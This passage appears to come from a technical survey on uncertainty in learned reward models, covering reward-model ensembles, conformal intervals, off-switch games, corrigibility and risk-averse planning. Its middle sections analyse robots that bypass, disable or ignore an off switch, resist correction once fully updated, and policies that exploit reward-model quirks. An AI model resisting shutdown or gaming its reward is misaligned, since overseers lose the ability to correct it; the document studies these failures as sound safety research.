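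Gleave and Irving needed true probabilities to measure the error in individual forecasts, so they trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its forecasts as the truth, and used it to generate labels for training the ensembles. Across comparisons, the rank correlation between an ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and at best 0.36 with 42. They describe this as explaining at most 13% of the variation in error. Choosing the 4,096 training comparisons on which the members disagreed most did no better than choosing 4,096 at random.

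The correlation is less bad than it looks, because even an exact posterior would not reach 1. A standard deviation gives the typical size of an error, and actual errors vary widely around it. By a rough calculation, if two thirds of an exact posterior's standard deviations lay within a factor of 1.5 of their median, their rank correlation with the errors would be only about 0.4. However, the test may make the ensemble look better than it is, because the stand-in for the truth is itself a reward model, and any mistake that all such models make would count as correct.

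Gleave and Irving suspected that fine-tuning from one pretrained model leaves the members of an ensemble too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues tested that idea by pretraining five language models from scratch, with different random seeds, at each of three sizes, then fine-tuning each one five times for each task. On data like the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. On new text, however, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when each picked the best of 16 summaries or chat answers. Ensembles across pretraining runs also chose better answers than ensembles that shared one run. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model preferred the summaries chosen by ensembles across runs to ordinary outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared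 a run and 85.3% for single models.

Since then, reward models have become much larger and researchers have found ways to produce ensembles with less compute, but it is still unclear whether ensemble members should share a starting point. *RewardUQ* reports large gains from starting every member from the same model, when that model has already been trained on millions of comparisons. This is compatible with Gleave and Irving's result, because the *RewardUQ* score mostly measures confident accuracy and the study did not repeat their test against known probabilities. A better shared starting point can make the average reward more accurate while the members still make the same mistakes as one another.

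Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train small reward networks from scratch for simulated robots and mazes, using only 60 comparisons, across 12 tasks. Their method treats the network's weights as an unknown state and each answer as a noisy measurement of it, and updates a normal distribution over the weights with an extended Kalman filter. To reduce computation, it tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions instead of over the network's thousands of weights, and each update uses only the newest answer. Learning took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for a Laplace approximation and 780 for a sampler over the network's last layer.

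On one task, with three random seeds, their method had the lowest ECE of the five methods they compared. An ensemble of five networks did better on the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. The ensemble also benefited significantly from choosing its own questions (p < 0.001), which fits Gleave and Irving's explanation for why pretrained ensembles did not benefit. For the Kalman filter, the benefit was small and not significant (p = 0.077).

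The filter's posterior width depends on settings that Zhou and Biyik chose by search, and they report that performance is sensitive to them. They set the noise variance of an answer to 0.07, for example. The answer to an evenly balanced comparison has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats one such answer as if it were at least three. The Bradley–Terry rule generated the synthetic labels, 5% to 10% of which were then flipped. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to annotators who wanted different things.

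### Intervals calibrated on held-out ratings

Conformal prediction is another way to get calibrated intervals, and it does not need a correct model. Suppose the walker rates 100 commutes from 0 to 10, and we set aside 99 of the ratings to compare with a model's predictions. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2, then the interval of 1.2 either side of the next prediction contains the walker's next rating with at least 90% probability. This is because the next error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and in 90 of them it is no larger than 1.2. A bad model makes the interval wider, but the probability is still at least 90%.

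Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this to reward models in their method, UARM. Their model predicts a distribution of ratings for each answer, divided into slices of equal probability. They use held-out ratings to find how many neighbouring slices an interval must span to contain the rating 90% of the time. Intervals are therefore wider where the model's predictions are more spread out. They prove that the intervals contain the rating at least 90% of the time on average if the new answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. Under stronger assumptions, including that the model learns the true distribution of ratings, this coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual answer as the data grow.

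In their main experiment, they took the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty under each method and calculated R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Ratings | Random half, no uncertainty estimates | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
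| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM was best on all three, though it beat the strongest competitor only narrowly on the first two. The comparison depends only on which answers each method ranks as most certain, so doubling the width of every interval would leave the table unchanged. The results are therefore evidence that the widths rank answers sensibly, but not that the intervals cover 90% of ratings.

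Conformal prediction also requires observations of the quantity its intervals cover. Here that quantity is a rating, but nobody observes the reward of either answer in a comparison. The guarantee would still hold for a walker who misjudges distances, but the intervals would contain that walker's mistaken ratings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals may become unreliable when training changes the kind of answers the language model gives.

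### Labels, wishes and optimisation

Each of these tests measures how well a model predicts labels or ratings from people, or from a simulated stand-in for them. If the labels do not reflect what people want, even a perfectly calibrated model learns the wrong reward. Gleave and Irving cite a 2019 project in which Ziegler and others collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries. The language model trained on them mostly copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and others blamed time pressure on the annotators, who could quickly accept a copied sentence as accurate. A reward model that predicted those annotators' choices perfectly would still favour copying.

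Optimisation causes a separate problem because it favours answers whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 1 answer in 100 has a quirk that makes the reward model score it above any answer without the quirk. About 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the quirk can add only about 0.02 to the ECE. But a system that generates 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick an answer with the quirk 47% of the time.

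Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of failure in ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. When they trained a chat model to maximize the ensemble's average reward, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, about 8% of answers were lists, and annotators preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward measured factual consistency with the source, they became shorter and dropped specific numbers.

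The same behaviours appeared when the researchers trained against individual members, so the members had made similar mistakes and averaging could not cancel them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same direction. Penalising disagreement during training cannot remove errors that all the members share.

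## Whether reward uncertainty gives a machine reason to defer

How a machine responds to correction can depend on the width of its reward posterior. Some researchers who want to keep AI systems under human control propose building machines that pursue what a person wants while remaining uncertain about what that is. Such a machine would have a reason to accept a veto, because the veto carries information about the reward. If the posterior is too narrow, the machine expects to learn little from a veto and loses that reason to accept it.

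### The value of letting someone say no

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

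A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't wait can only act if U is positive on average and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from waiting is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If the robot would otherwise act, Δ equals E[max(−U, 0)], the expected loss that the person's veto prevents.

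*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, a co-inventor of the off-switch game. A software assistant is uncertain about U, the value its user would get from an expensive hotel, and its belief about U is uniform from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, the user agrees 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the belief is instead uniform from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The second assistant gains only 0.5 from asking, compared with 8 for the first, because it is more confident that the user would like the hotel.

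The robot gains nothing by waiting if it is certain of U. If the person presses the switch for reasons unrelated to U, waiting amounts to choosing at random between acting and switching off, which is never better than the better of those two options and is usually worse.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a robot a noisy observation of U and varied the standard deviation of its belief. The robot produced the most value when this matched the standard deviation of the correct posterior. Increasing it further made the robot wait more often but produce less value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

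### What an overconfident robot thinks asking is worth

Suppose the detour on the muddy path now takes 3.6 steps, and a robot is considering sending the walker through the mud. If the walker refuses, they take the pavement. The mud is worth −w and the pavement −3.6, so U = 3.6 − w. For a normal belief about U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − |μ| Φ(−|μ|/σ),

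where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability.

The robot that wrongly assumes β = 1 has a posterior for w with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.23, so μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.23. It values asking at only about 0.0003 steps, because it sees about a 0.4% chance that the mud is the wrong choice and expects to lose less than a tenth of a step if it is. Almost any inconvenience from asking outweighs this benefit, so the robot sends the walker through the mud. But the true w is 4, so asking a walker who answers correctly would have saved 0.4 steps, more than a thousand times the robot's estimate.

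A robot that infers β along with w, using the uniform prior on β from 0.25 to 2, has a posterior for w with mean 3.7 and standard deviation 1.1. It already leans towards the pavement, but asking is still worth about 0.39 steps to it. With a prior on β from 0.5 to 2, which still includes the walker's true β, asking would be worth only about 0.06 steps.

### When the person makes mistakes

A person who sometimes gives the wrong answer is less useful to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model milder errors with the Boltzmann rule, so that the person allows the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). (They define the coefficient the other way up, so that 0 means perfectly rational.) Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], and for a normal belief the gain is

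Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting because the person's decisions depend on U, and it grows with the variance of the robot's belief. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if the person overruled it at random.

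The table shows the value of asking in the walker example, first when the answers are always right and then when they are as noisy as the robot assumes the walker's choices are.

| Robot | Answers always right | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes β = 1 | 0.0003 | −0.20 |
| Infers β and w together | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The overconfident robot now expects asking to do harm, because it attributes nearly every refusal to error. In fact, a walker with β = 0.5 and w = 4 would refuse the mud 55% of the time, and asking would save an average of 0.22 steps compared with going straight through.

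Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the normal belief and the Boltzmann rule. They show that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that U is positive, the average gain g when it is, the average loss l when it isn't, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting when

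(1 − p) r₋ l > p (1 − r₊) g,

which means that the losses the person would prevent outweigh the gains they would wrongly block. Waiting beats switching off when p r₊ g > (1 − p)(1 − r₋) l. (The first condition follows from their proof. The printed version omits a term and could never hold.)

For the overconfident robot, the left side of the first condition is at most 0.0003 and p × g is about 0.6. So the robot should ask only if the walker wrongly refuses the mud less than about once in 2,000. Robots with wider beliefs can tolerate more mistakes. In the hotel example, suppose the user gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether or not they would like the hotel. The assistant whose belief runs from −40 to 60 should ask if that probability is below about 31%. Neth calculates that for the assistant whose belief runs from −10 to 90, the limit is about 1.2%.

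Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. An assistant that hears the user's answer but can still act as it likes never expects to lose by listening. But with an error rate of 2%, the confident assistant would book the hotel whatever the user said, so listening wouldn't give the user any control.

Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior is right to ignore someone who is often wrong. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard. I think this is the most important criticism of the game for anyone working with reward posteriors, because demonstrations can leave parts of the prior permanently uncorrected.

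The second problem Neth raises is that a machine may not value information at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible machine should allow that it might update wrongly, and it can then rationally turn down free information.

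### When the robot knows things the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the person and the robot separate pieces of information. In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

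| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, because older code then also runs on version 1.0, where it earns 3.

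In this example both sides are rational, want the same thing and have correct beliefs, yet the best assistant sometimes bypasses the user. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant knows nothing useful that the user doesn't, or if it can first tell the user everything it knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant should always ask if the user knows only the first digit of the version. If the user knows the full version number, the assistant should ask about only one of two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

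So a robot that bypasses the person isn't necessarily overconfident. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a game may not capture everything the person wants, in which case the policy with the highest payoff can still be undesirable.

### Learning the reward before deciding whether to defer

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the robot learn its belief, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take as given. The person sends a set of choices between pairs of options, and the robot fits a Gaussian process to them, which gives an estimate and an uncertainty for the value of every option. The robot then decides whether to adopt a new option, keep the old one or let the person choose. The table shows when deferring is best.

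| Person | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring is never worse | Deferring is always best |
| Makes random errors | Deferring is never best | Depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty |

If each question has a cost, a robot without uncertainty never asks, even when the person is rational.

Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, each of whom sent 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only the single most probable utility function never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the posterior did defer, and their decisions differed little. They conclude that approximating the uncertainty is much better than ignoring it. This holds for the approximation errors they tested, but the robot knew the distribution of the simulated people's preferences and how noisy their choices were. They leave the effect of the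 prior to future work. The robot on the muddy path has a posterior so narrow that it behaves like a robot without uncertainty.

### Obedience when the model is wrong

Milli and colleagues study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They measure how often it obeys and how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys. If its model is right, a robot that acts on its posterior mean earns at least as much on average as the obedient robot. It should always obey only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it gradually stops following mistaken orders. When the person is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying but takes longer to learn.

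These results change when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions and ten true features, robots whose models included irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct features, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models lacked some of the true features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. This is probably because a robot with fewer features has fewer ways to explain an order, so it more readily treats a sensible order as a mistake.

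Milli and colleagues also find that a wrong β doesn't affect the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the error only rescales the reward. It can affect a robot that uses the posterior mean, since β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. They suggest that the simpler maximum-likelihood robot may therefore be safer. On the muddy path, though, the step penalty is known, so the maximum-likelihood robot still picks the mud over a 3.6-step detour if it assumes β = 1.

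Orders can correct this robot, but slowly. Suppose it has seen the walker's hundred choices at d = 2, assumes β = 1, and treats each order at d = 3.6 as another noisy choice. It would comply only after about 20 consecutive orders to take the pavement. But the walker's orders are noisy too, and only 55% of them would be for the pavement, so the robot would need roughly 200 orders before its estimate of w passed 3.6.

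### Robots that ignore the off switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which orders never correct the robot. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if a hidden number θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. Both values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. The robot doesn't know this error is possible.

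The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it rates that action above the safe one for either value of θ. The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of games, and the loss from these games averages 2.5, more than the other games can earn. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth at least 2 and switching off is worth 0.

The faulty robot's belief about θ is perfectly calibrated. The robot is uncertain and knows that the person has information it lacks, but none of the possibilities it considers would make the person right to stop it. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problem. If the robot on the muddy path had a uniform prior on w from 0 to 3.5, every value it considered would favour the mud over a 3.6-step detour, so asking would be worth exactly 0 and no number of refusals would make it prefer the detour.

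Carey also tries several repairs. A robot with a hard-coded rule to obey the switch works well, and the game is then worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot avoids the situations in which the switch works if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down too. Giving it exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing makes the outcome depend on incidental details, such as whether avoiding the switch slightly lowers or raises its reward. Carey concludes that a working off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally on one small component that engineers can verify.

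### Fully updated deference

A further objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, applies even to a robot that starts out uncertain and learns well. The robot accepts being switched off because the person's decision is evidence about the reward. But it could also learn about the reward by watching the person, asking questions or reading what people have written. Once it has used all this evidence, the person's attempt to switch it off gives it no new information. If it still has uncertainty that no evidence could remove, it maximises the average reward over the remaining possibilities, as though that average were a known reward. If that average differs from what the person wants, the robot resists correction just as a robot with a fixed, wrong reward would.

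The problem can also arise before the robot has finished learning. A robot that expects to know the reward well later may calculate that it is better to stay switched on, learn, and then act. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the only source of information, but they acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide.

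One reply is that a robot that has learned correctly needs less correction. Suppose two robots have watched the walker for 1,000 mornings at d = 2 and must now choose a route when the detour takes 3.6 steps. One knows that β is 0.5, and the other assumes that it is 1. Both value asking at about 0.0001 steps or less. The first robot estimates w at 4 ± 0.14 and rightly chooses the pavement, so little would be lost if it never asked again. The second sends the walker through the mud every time. Both have stopped deferring, but only the second does harm, because its demonstrator model is wrong.

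Defenders of reward uncertainty argue that the objection is about misspecification. If the prior gives the true reward some probability and the model of the person is right, the posterior moves towards the truth wherever the evidence can distinguish it. Critics can accept this and still object. They wanted the machine to accept correction as a safeguard against its designers getting the prior or the model wrong, and uncertainty within a wrong model doesn't provide that safeguard. Defenders can also say that full updating may be a long way off, or that our models of human behaviour may improve fast enough to keep pace with the machines. Either would delay the problem, but neither would remove the dependence on the model.

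The objection is slightly weaker because watching a person doesn't reveal everything. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a perfectly rational person's choice can leave a robot unsure between two goals, if every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and the person takes the only best action for the first goal, which is one of two actions tied for best for the second. The robot's belief in the first goal then rises only to 2/3. Similarly, a robot with a wide posterior on G, the reward for getting home, still has a good reason to ask before booking a room near work.

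But a robot can be very uncertain about the reward and still have no reason to ask. Walkers A and B make the same choices at every detour length, although A has w = 4 and B, who underestimates distances, has w = 2. Suppose a robot thinks it is equally likely to be helping A or B, and the detour takes three steps. The pavement is better by 1 for A, and the mud is better by 1 for B. Both walkers would ask for the pavement 62% of the time, so their answers don't help the robot tell them apart, and asking is worth exactly 0.

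### The probability that has to be right

To decide when to defer, the robot needs accurate estimates of how likely the person would be to be right to overrule it and how likely they would be to overrule it by mistake. Its posterior doesn't need to be wide in general, but both estimates must be accurate in the cases where the robot's model is wrong, because the person's veto is most useful there.

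A small doubt about the model can account for nearly all the value of asking. Suppose that after seeing the walker's hundred choices, the robot gives 95% probability to β = 1 and 5% to β = 0.5. Asking about the 3.6-step detour is then worth about 0.023 steps if the walker answers correctly, more than sixty times the 0.0003 the robot calculates when it is sure that β = 1. This doubt cannot come from more mornings at d = 2, because both values of β explain those choices equally well. It could come from experience with other people or from the answers themselves. If the walker's answers are noisy, a robot that assumes β = 1 expects refusals about 36% of the time, but the walker refuses 55% of the time. After 25 answers, the gap would typically be about two standard errors.

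Average coverage is a poor check on this probability. Suppose that of every hundred walkers who take the two-step detour on 73 mornings, 95 have β = 1 and 5 have β = 0.5. If the robot assumes β = 1 for everyone, its 95% intervals for w contain the true value for about 90% of these walkers. Coverage is only about five percentage points too low, yet the robot undervalues the question by a factor of more than sixty.

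## Acting cautiously or abstaining on the strength of a reward posterior

A robot with nobody to ask can still use the width of its posterior, either by choosing an action that does tolerably well under most of the rewards it considers plausible or by declining to act. Maximising the average return over the posterior does neither, because with a linear reward this is the same as planning for the posterior mean, so the width does not affect the choice.

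### Planning for the bad tail

Let X be the return of a policy, which is uncertain because the reward is. For a level α such as 0.95, value-at-risk (VaR) is the return that the policy reaches with probability α, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return in the cases that fall below it:

VaR_α[X] = sup{x : P(X ≥ x) ≥ α}

CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]]

Brown and Niekum's percentile bounds on regret are estimates of a value-at-risk.

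Suppose the walker with β = 0.5 and w = 4 now faces a detour of 3.8 steps. A robot that infers β along with w has a posterior for w with mean 3.7 and standard deviation 1.1. The mud's mean reward is therefore −3.7, so a robot that uses the mean narrowly prefers the mud to the detour, whose reward is −3.8. But the mud's VaR at 0.95 is about −5.8 and its CVaR about −6.4, so a robot that uses either measure takes the detour, which is better for this walker by 0.2. The two measures differ most when the tail is long. If 4% of the posterior moved to w = 100, the VaR would drop only to about −6.7, while the CVaR would drop below −80.

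Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mix the two attitudes. Their method, BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[X],

where λ = 1 ignores risk and λ = 0 considers only the tail. The robot above takes the detour unless λ exceeds about 0.95. BROIL describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return under each sampled reward is then a linear function of those frequencies, and a standard formula for CVaR keeps the whole problem linear, so a computer can solve it efficiently even with thousands of states. Optimising VaR directly is NP-hard. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the same objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

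One of their case studies follows a factory machine through four stages of ageing. In each stage the operator can replace parts, at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. There are no demonstrations, so all the uncertainty comes from the prior. With λ = 1 the best policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it always replaces them in the last stage and sometimes does so in the two stages before. It randomises because both actions have uncertain costs, and mixing them spreads the risk. Randomising would not help on the muddy path, where the detour's penalty is certain.

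### Treating a designer's reward as evidence

Similar caution can help when someone writes a reward function by hand and forgets something. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives through it.

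Their robot treats the reward function Alice writes as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a function if the resulting behaviour, in the environment she had in mind, scores well under her true reward. This is the Boltzmann rule applied to the choice of a reward function, with β measuring how good she is at designing them. One of their two approximations turns the problem back into IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's function, then infers a reward as if it had received β demonstrations of that behaviour.

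No lava appears in the training environment, so every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The weight is therefore unidentifiable, and its posterior equals its prior. The robot then plans for the worst reward among its posterior samples. Suppose a shortcut across one lava square saves two steps, each with a penalty of 1. If the prior on the square's reward is uniform from −10 to 10, the worst sample is near −10 and the robot goes around. If the prior runs only from −1 to 1, the robot crosses. With the wider prior, the robot would also avoid a square whose true reward is +10, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava.

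Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map replaced 5% of the ground with lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, it avoided the lava reliably, whereas the literal robot often did not. It also did well in a harder version, where it saw only 50 noisy measurements of each square and nobody had defined a lava feature. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. These results depend on a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no linear reward on those values would represent what Alice wants.

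Worst-case planning over posterior samples also does not correspond to a fixed probability level. With a normal posterior, the worst of 10 samples lies on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 lies 3.2 below. Drawing more samples therefore makes the robot more cautious even though the posterior has not changed.

### Cautious compared with what

A risk-averse robot needs a reference point, unlike a robot that maximises average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions. If the features of the second action define zero, the robot picks the first only if it is better under every sampled reward. On the muddy path, a robot that measures from the detour takes the mud only if every sampled w is below 3.8, while one that measures from the mud takes the detour only if every sampled w is above 3.8. If the same posterior gives samples on both sides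 of 3.8, each robot therefore stays with its own reference, and they make opposite choices. In the comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best reference was the behaviour that Alice's function produced in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training map.

In BROIL's second case study, the demonstrator crosses only white squares, and the robot must then get out of a corner where the shortest route leads through red ones. Brown, Niekum and Petrik compared two versions of their method, both with λ = 0. The version that measured return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red entirely. The version that measured absolute return took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares also carried large penalties under some sampled rewards, and a short path limited the total penalty.

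An unidentifiable reward direction that doesn't affect the choice can distort the absolute version further. Suppose both routes end at home, which has an unknown reward G with a standard deviation of 10. Uncertainty about w alone put the mud's CVaR about 2.7 below its average. Once the return includes G, uncertainty about G lowers the CVaR of both routes equally, and uncertainty about w lowers the mud's by only about 0.1 more. The robot then behaves almost as if it knew w. Measuring each route's return relative to the other's removes G and restores the caution.

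Brown, Niekum and Petrik found that both versions of BROIL did better than two older methods, one that plans for the worst case and one that ignores risk. They scored every method by its returns under the rewards in the robot's own posterior, so the comparison shows that BROIL optimises its objective well, but not whether the posterior was right. They write that the method does not guarantee safety.

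### Cautious policies under the true reward

Bajgar and colleagues provide that missing comparison on the hundred random grids where they tested coverage. For each method, they computed one policy that maximises the average return over the method's posterior and one that maximises CVaR over its worst 10%. The table gives each policy's score under the true reward and under the reference, ValueWalk's posterior. Under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

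| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return under the posterior | CVaR under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 76 | 108 | 62 |
| QVIRL, mean | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 37 | 27 | 14 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64 | −4 |

With ValueWalk's nearly exact posterior, caution made no measurable difference to the true return. With QVIRL's, it lowered the true return by about 4 points, and the gain in CVaR was within the noise. Caution helped most with AVRIL, whose posterior was far too narrow. Its cautious policy earned 37 where its ordinary policy did worse than random. AVRIL's uncertainty may still have been larger in unfamiliar squares than in familiar ones, which is enough to steer a policy away from them. Even so, its cautious policy earned about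 half as much as either of ValueWalk's. (Bajgar and colleagues write that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for every method, but their own figures show AVRIL's rising.)

In the last row, the policy that is best under the true reward has a CVaR of −4 under the posterior, so a cautious robot that required a CVaR of at least 0, for example, would reject it. That policy crosses many squares that the demonstrations never reached.

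### Penalising uncertain rewards in training

In a related approach, developers who train language models on a learned reward lower it wherever the members of an ensemble of reward models disagree, so that training doesn't push the language model towards answers that only some members score highly. Common rules use the ensemble's minimum reward, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. RLHF normally includes a penalty, with weight τ, for moving away from a reference model. They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed reward distribution with a worse one but pays τ times the KL divergence between the two. The reward that survives this is

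r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)].

As τ grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the worst value the distribution allows. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2τ), so the coefficient on the variance, which developers otherwise tune by hand, is 1/(2τ). A different derivation, which treats the reward as evidence that an answer is optimal and averages over the uncertainty, adds σ²/(2τ) to the mean instead. The penalty therefore comes from a decision to guard against error, not from Bayesian inference about the reward alone.

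The normal formula can penalize uncertainty too heavily. Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give an answer a reward of 1 and two give it −1. With τ = 0.2, the exact formula gives about −0.7, while the normal one gives about −1.2, which is lower than any member's reward. The variance estimate is also unreliable in small ensembles, and with five members it is typically off by about 70%.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the real uncertainty. The penalty depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation that is three times too small makes the penalty nine times too small. They suspect that developers' hand-tuned multiples have been compensating for such errors.

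Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the same dependence as an explicit assumption, that the expected error in the reward is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Singha's agent measures uncertainty in two ways, by disagreement σ_m among several value estimates and by disagreement σ_h among annotators, and divides each action's estimated value μ by

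1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h),

where λ, α and β are weights the designer chooses. In grid worlds with "trap" squares that pay the agent but count against the true objective, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard learner.

The assumption held in those grids because of how Singha simulated the three annotators. One was accurate, one was mildly attracted to the traps, and one gave the traps wildly varying rewards, so disagreement was highest exactly where the reward was wrong. Had all three been attracted to the traps equally, σ_h would have been near zero there. In the smallest grid, the ensemble signal alone still cut visits from about 16 to 4, and the full method cut them to about 0. Some of the other figures need care, since Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns in that grid, but the average returns in the same table, 9.1 and −4.0, differ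 by 13.1.

Dividing by uncertainty also raises an action's score when its value is negative. For the walker, with λ = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on a standard deviation of 1.1, the mud's value rises from −3.7 to −2.4, so the robot's uncertainty makes the mud look much better than the detour. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers an action's score only for positive values.

### Declining to act above a threshold

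A simpler rule is to act only if the posterior probability of harm, q, is at most α, and otherwise to fall back on something known to be safe. The error rate among the cases where the robot acts is then

P(harm | act) = E[P(harm | q) | q ≤ α] = E[q | q ≤ α] ≤ α.

The middle step requires that harm occur in a fraction q of the cases to which the robot assigns probability q, for every q up to α. If the demonstrator model is right, an exact posterior has this property on average over walkers drawn from the prior, but not for each walker. Errors in q do not cancel out, because the rule allows the cases where q is too low and blocks those where it is too high.

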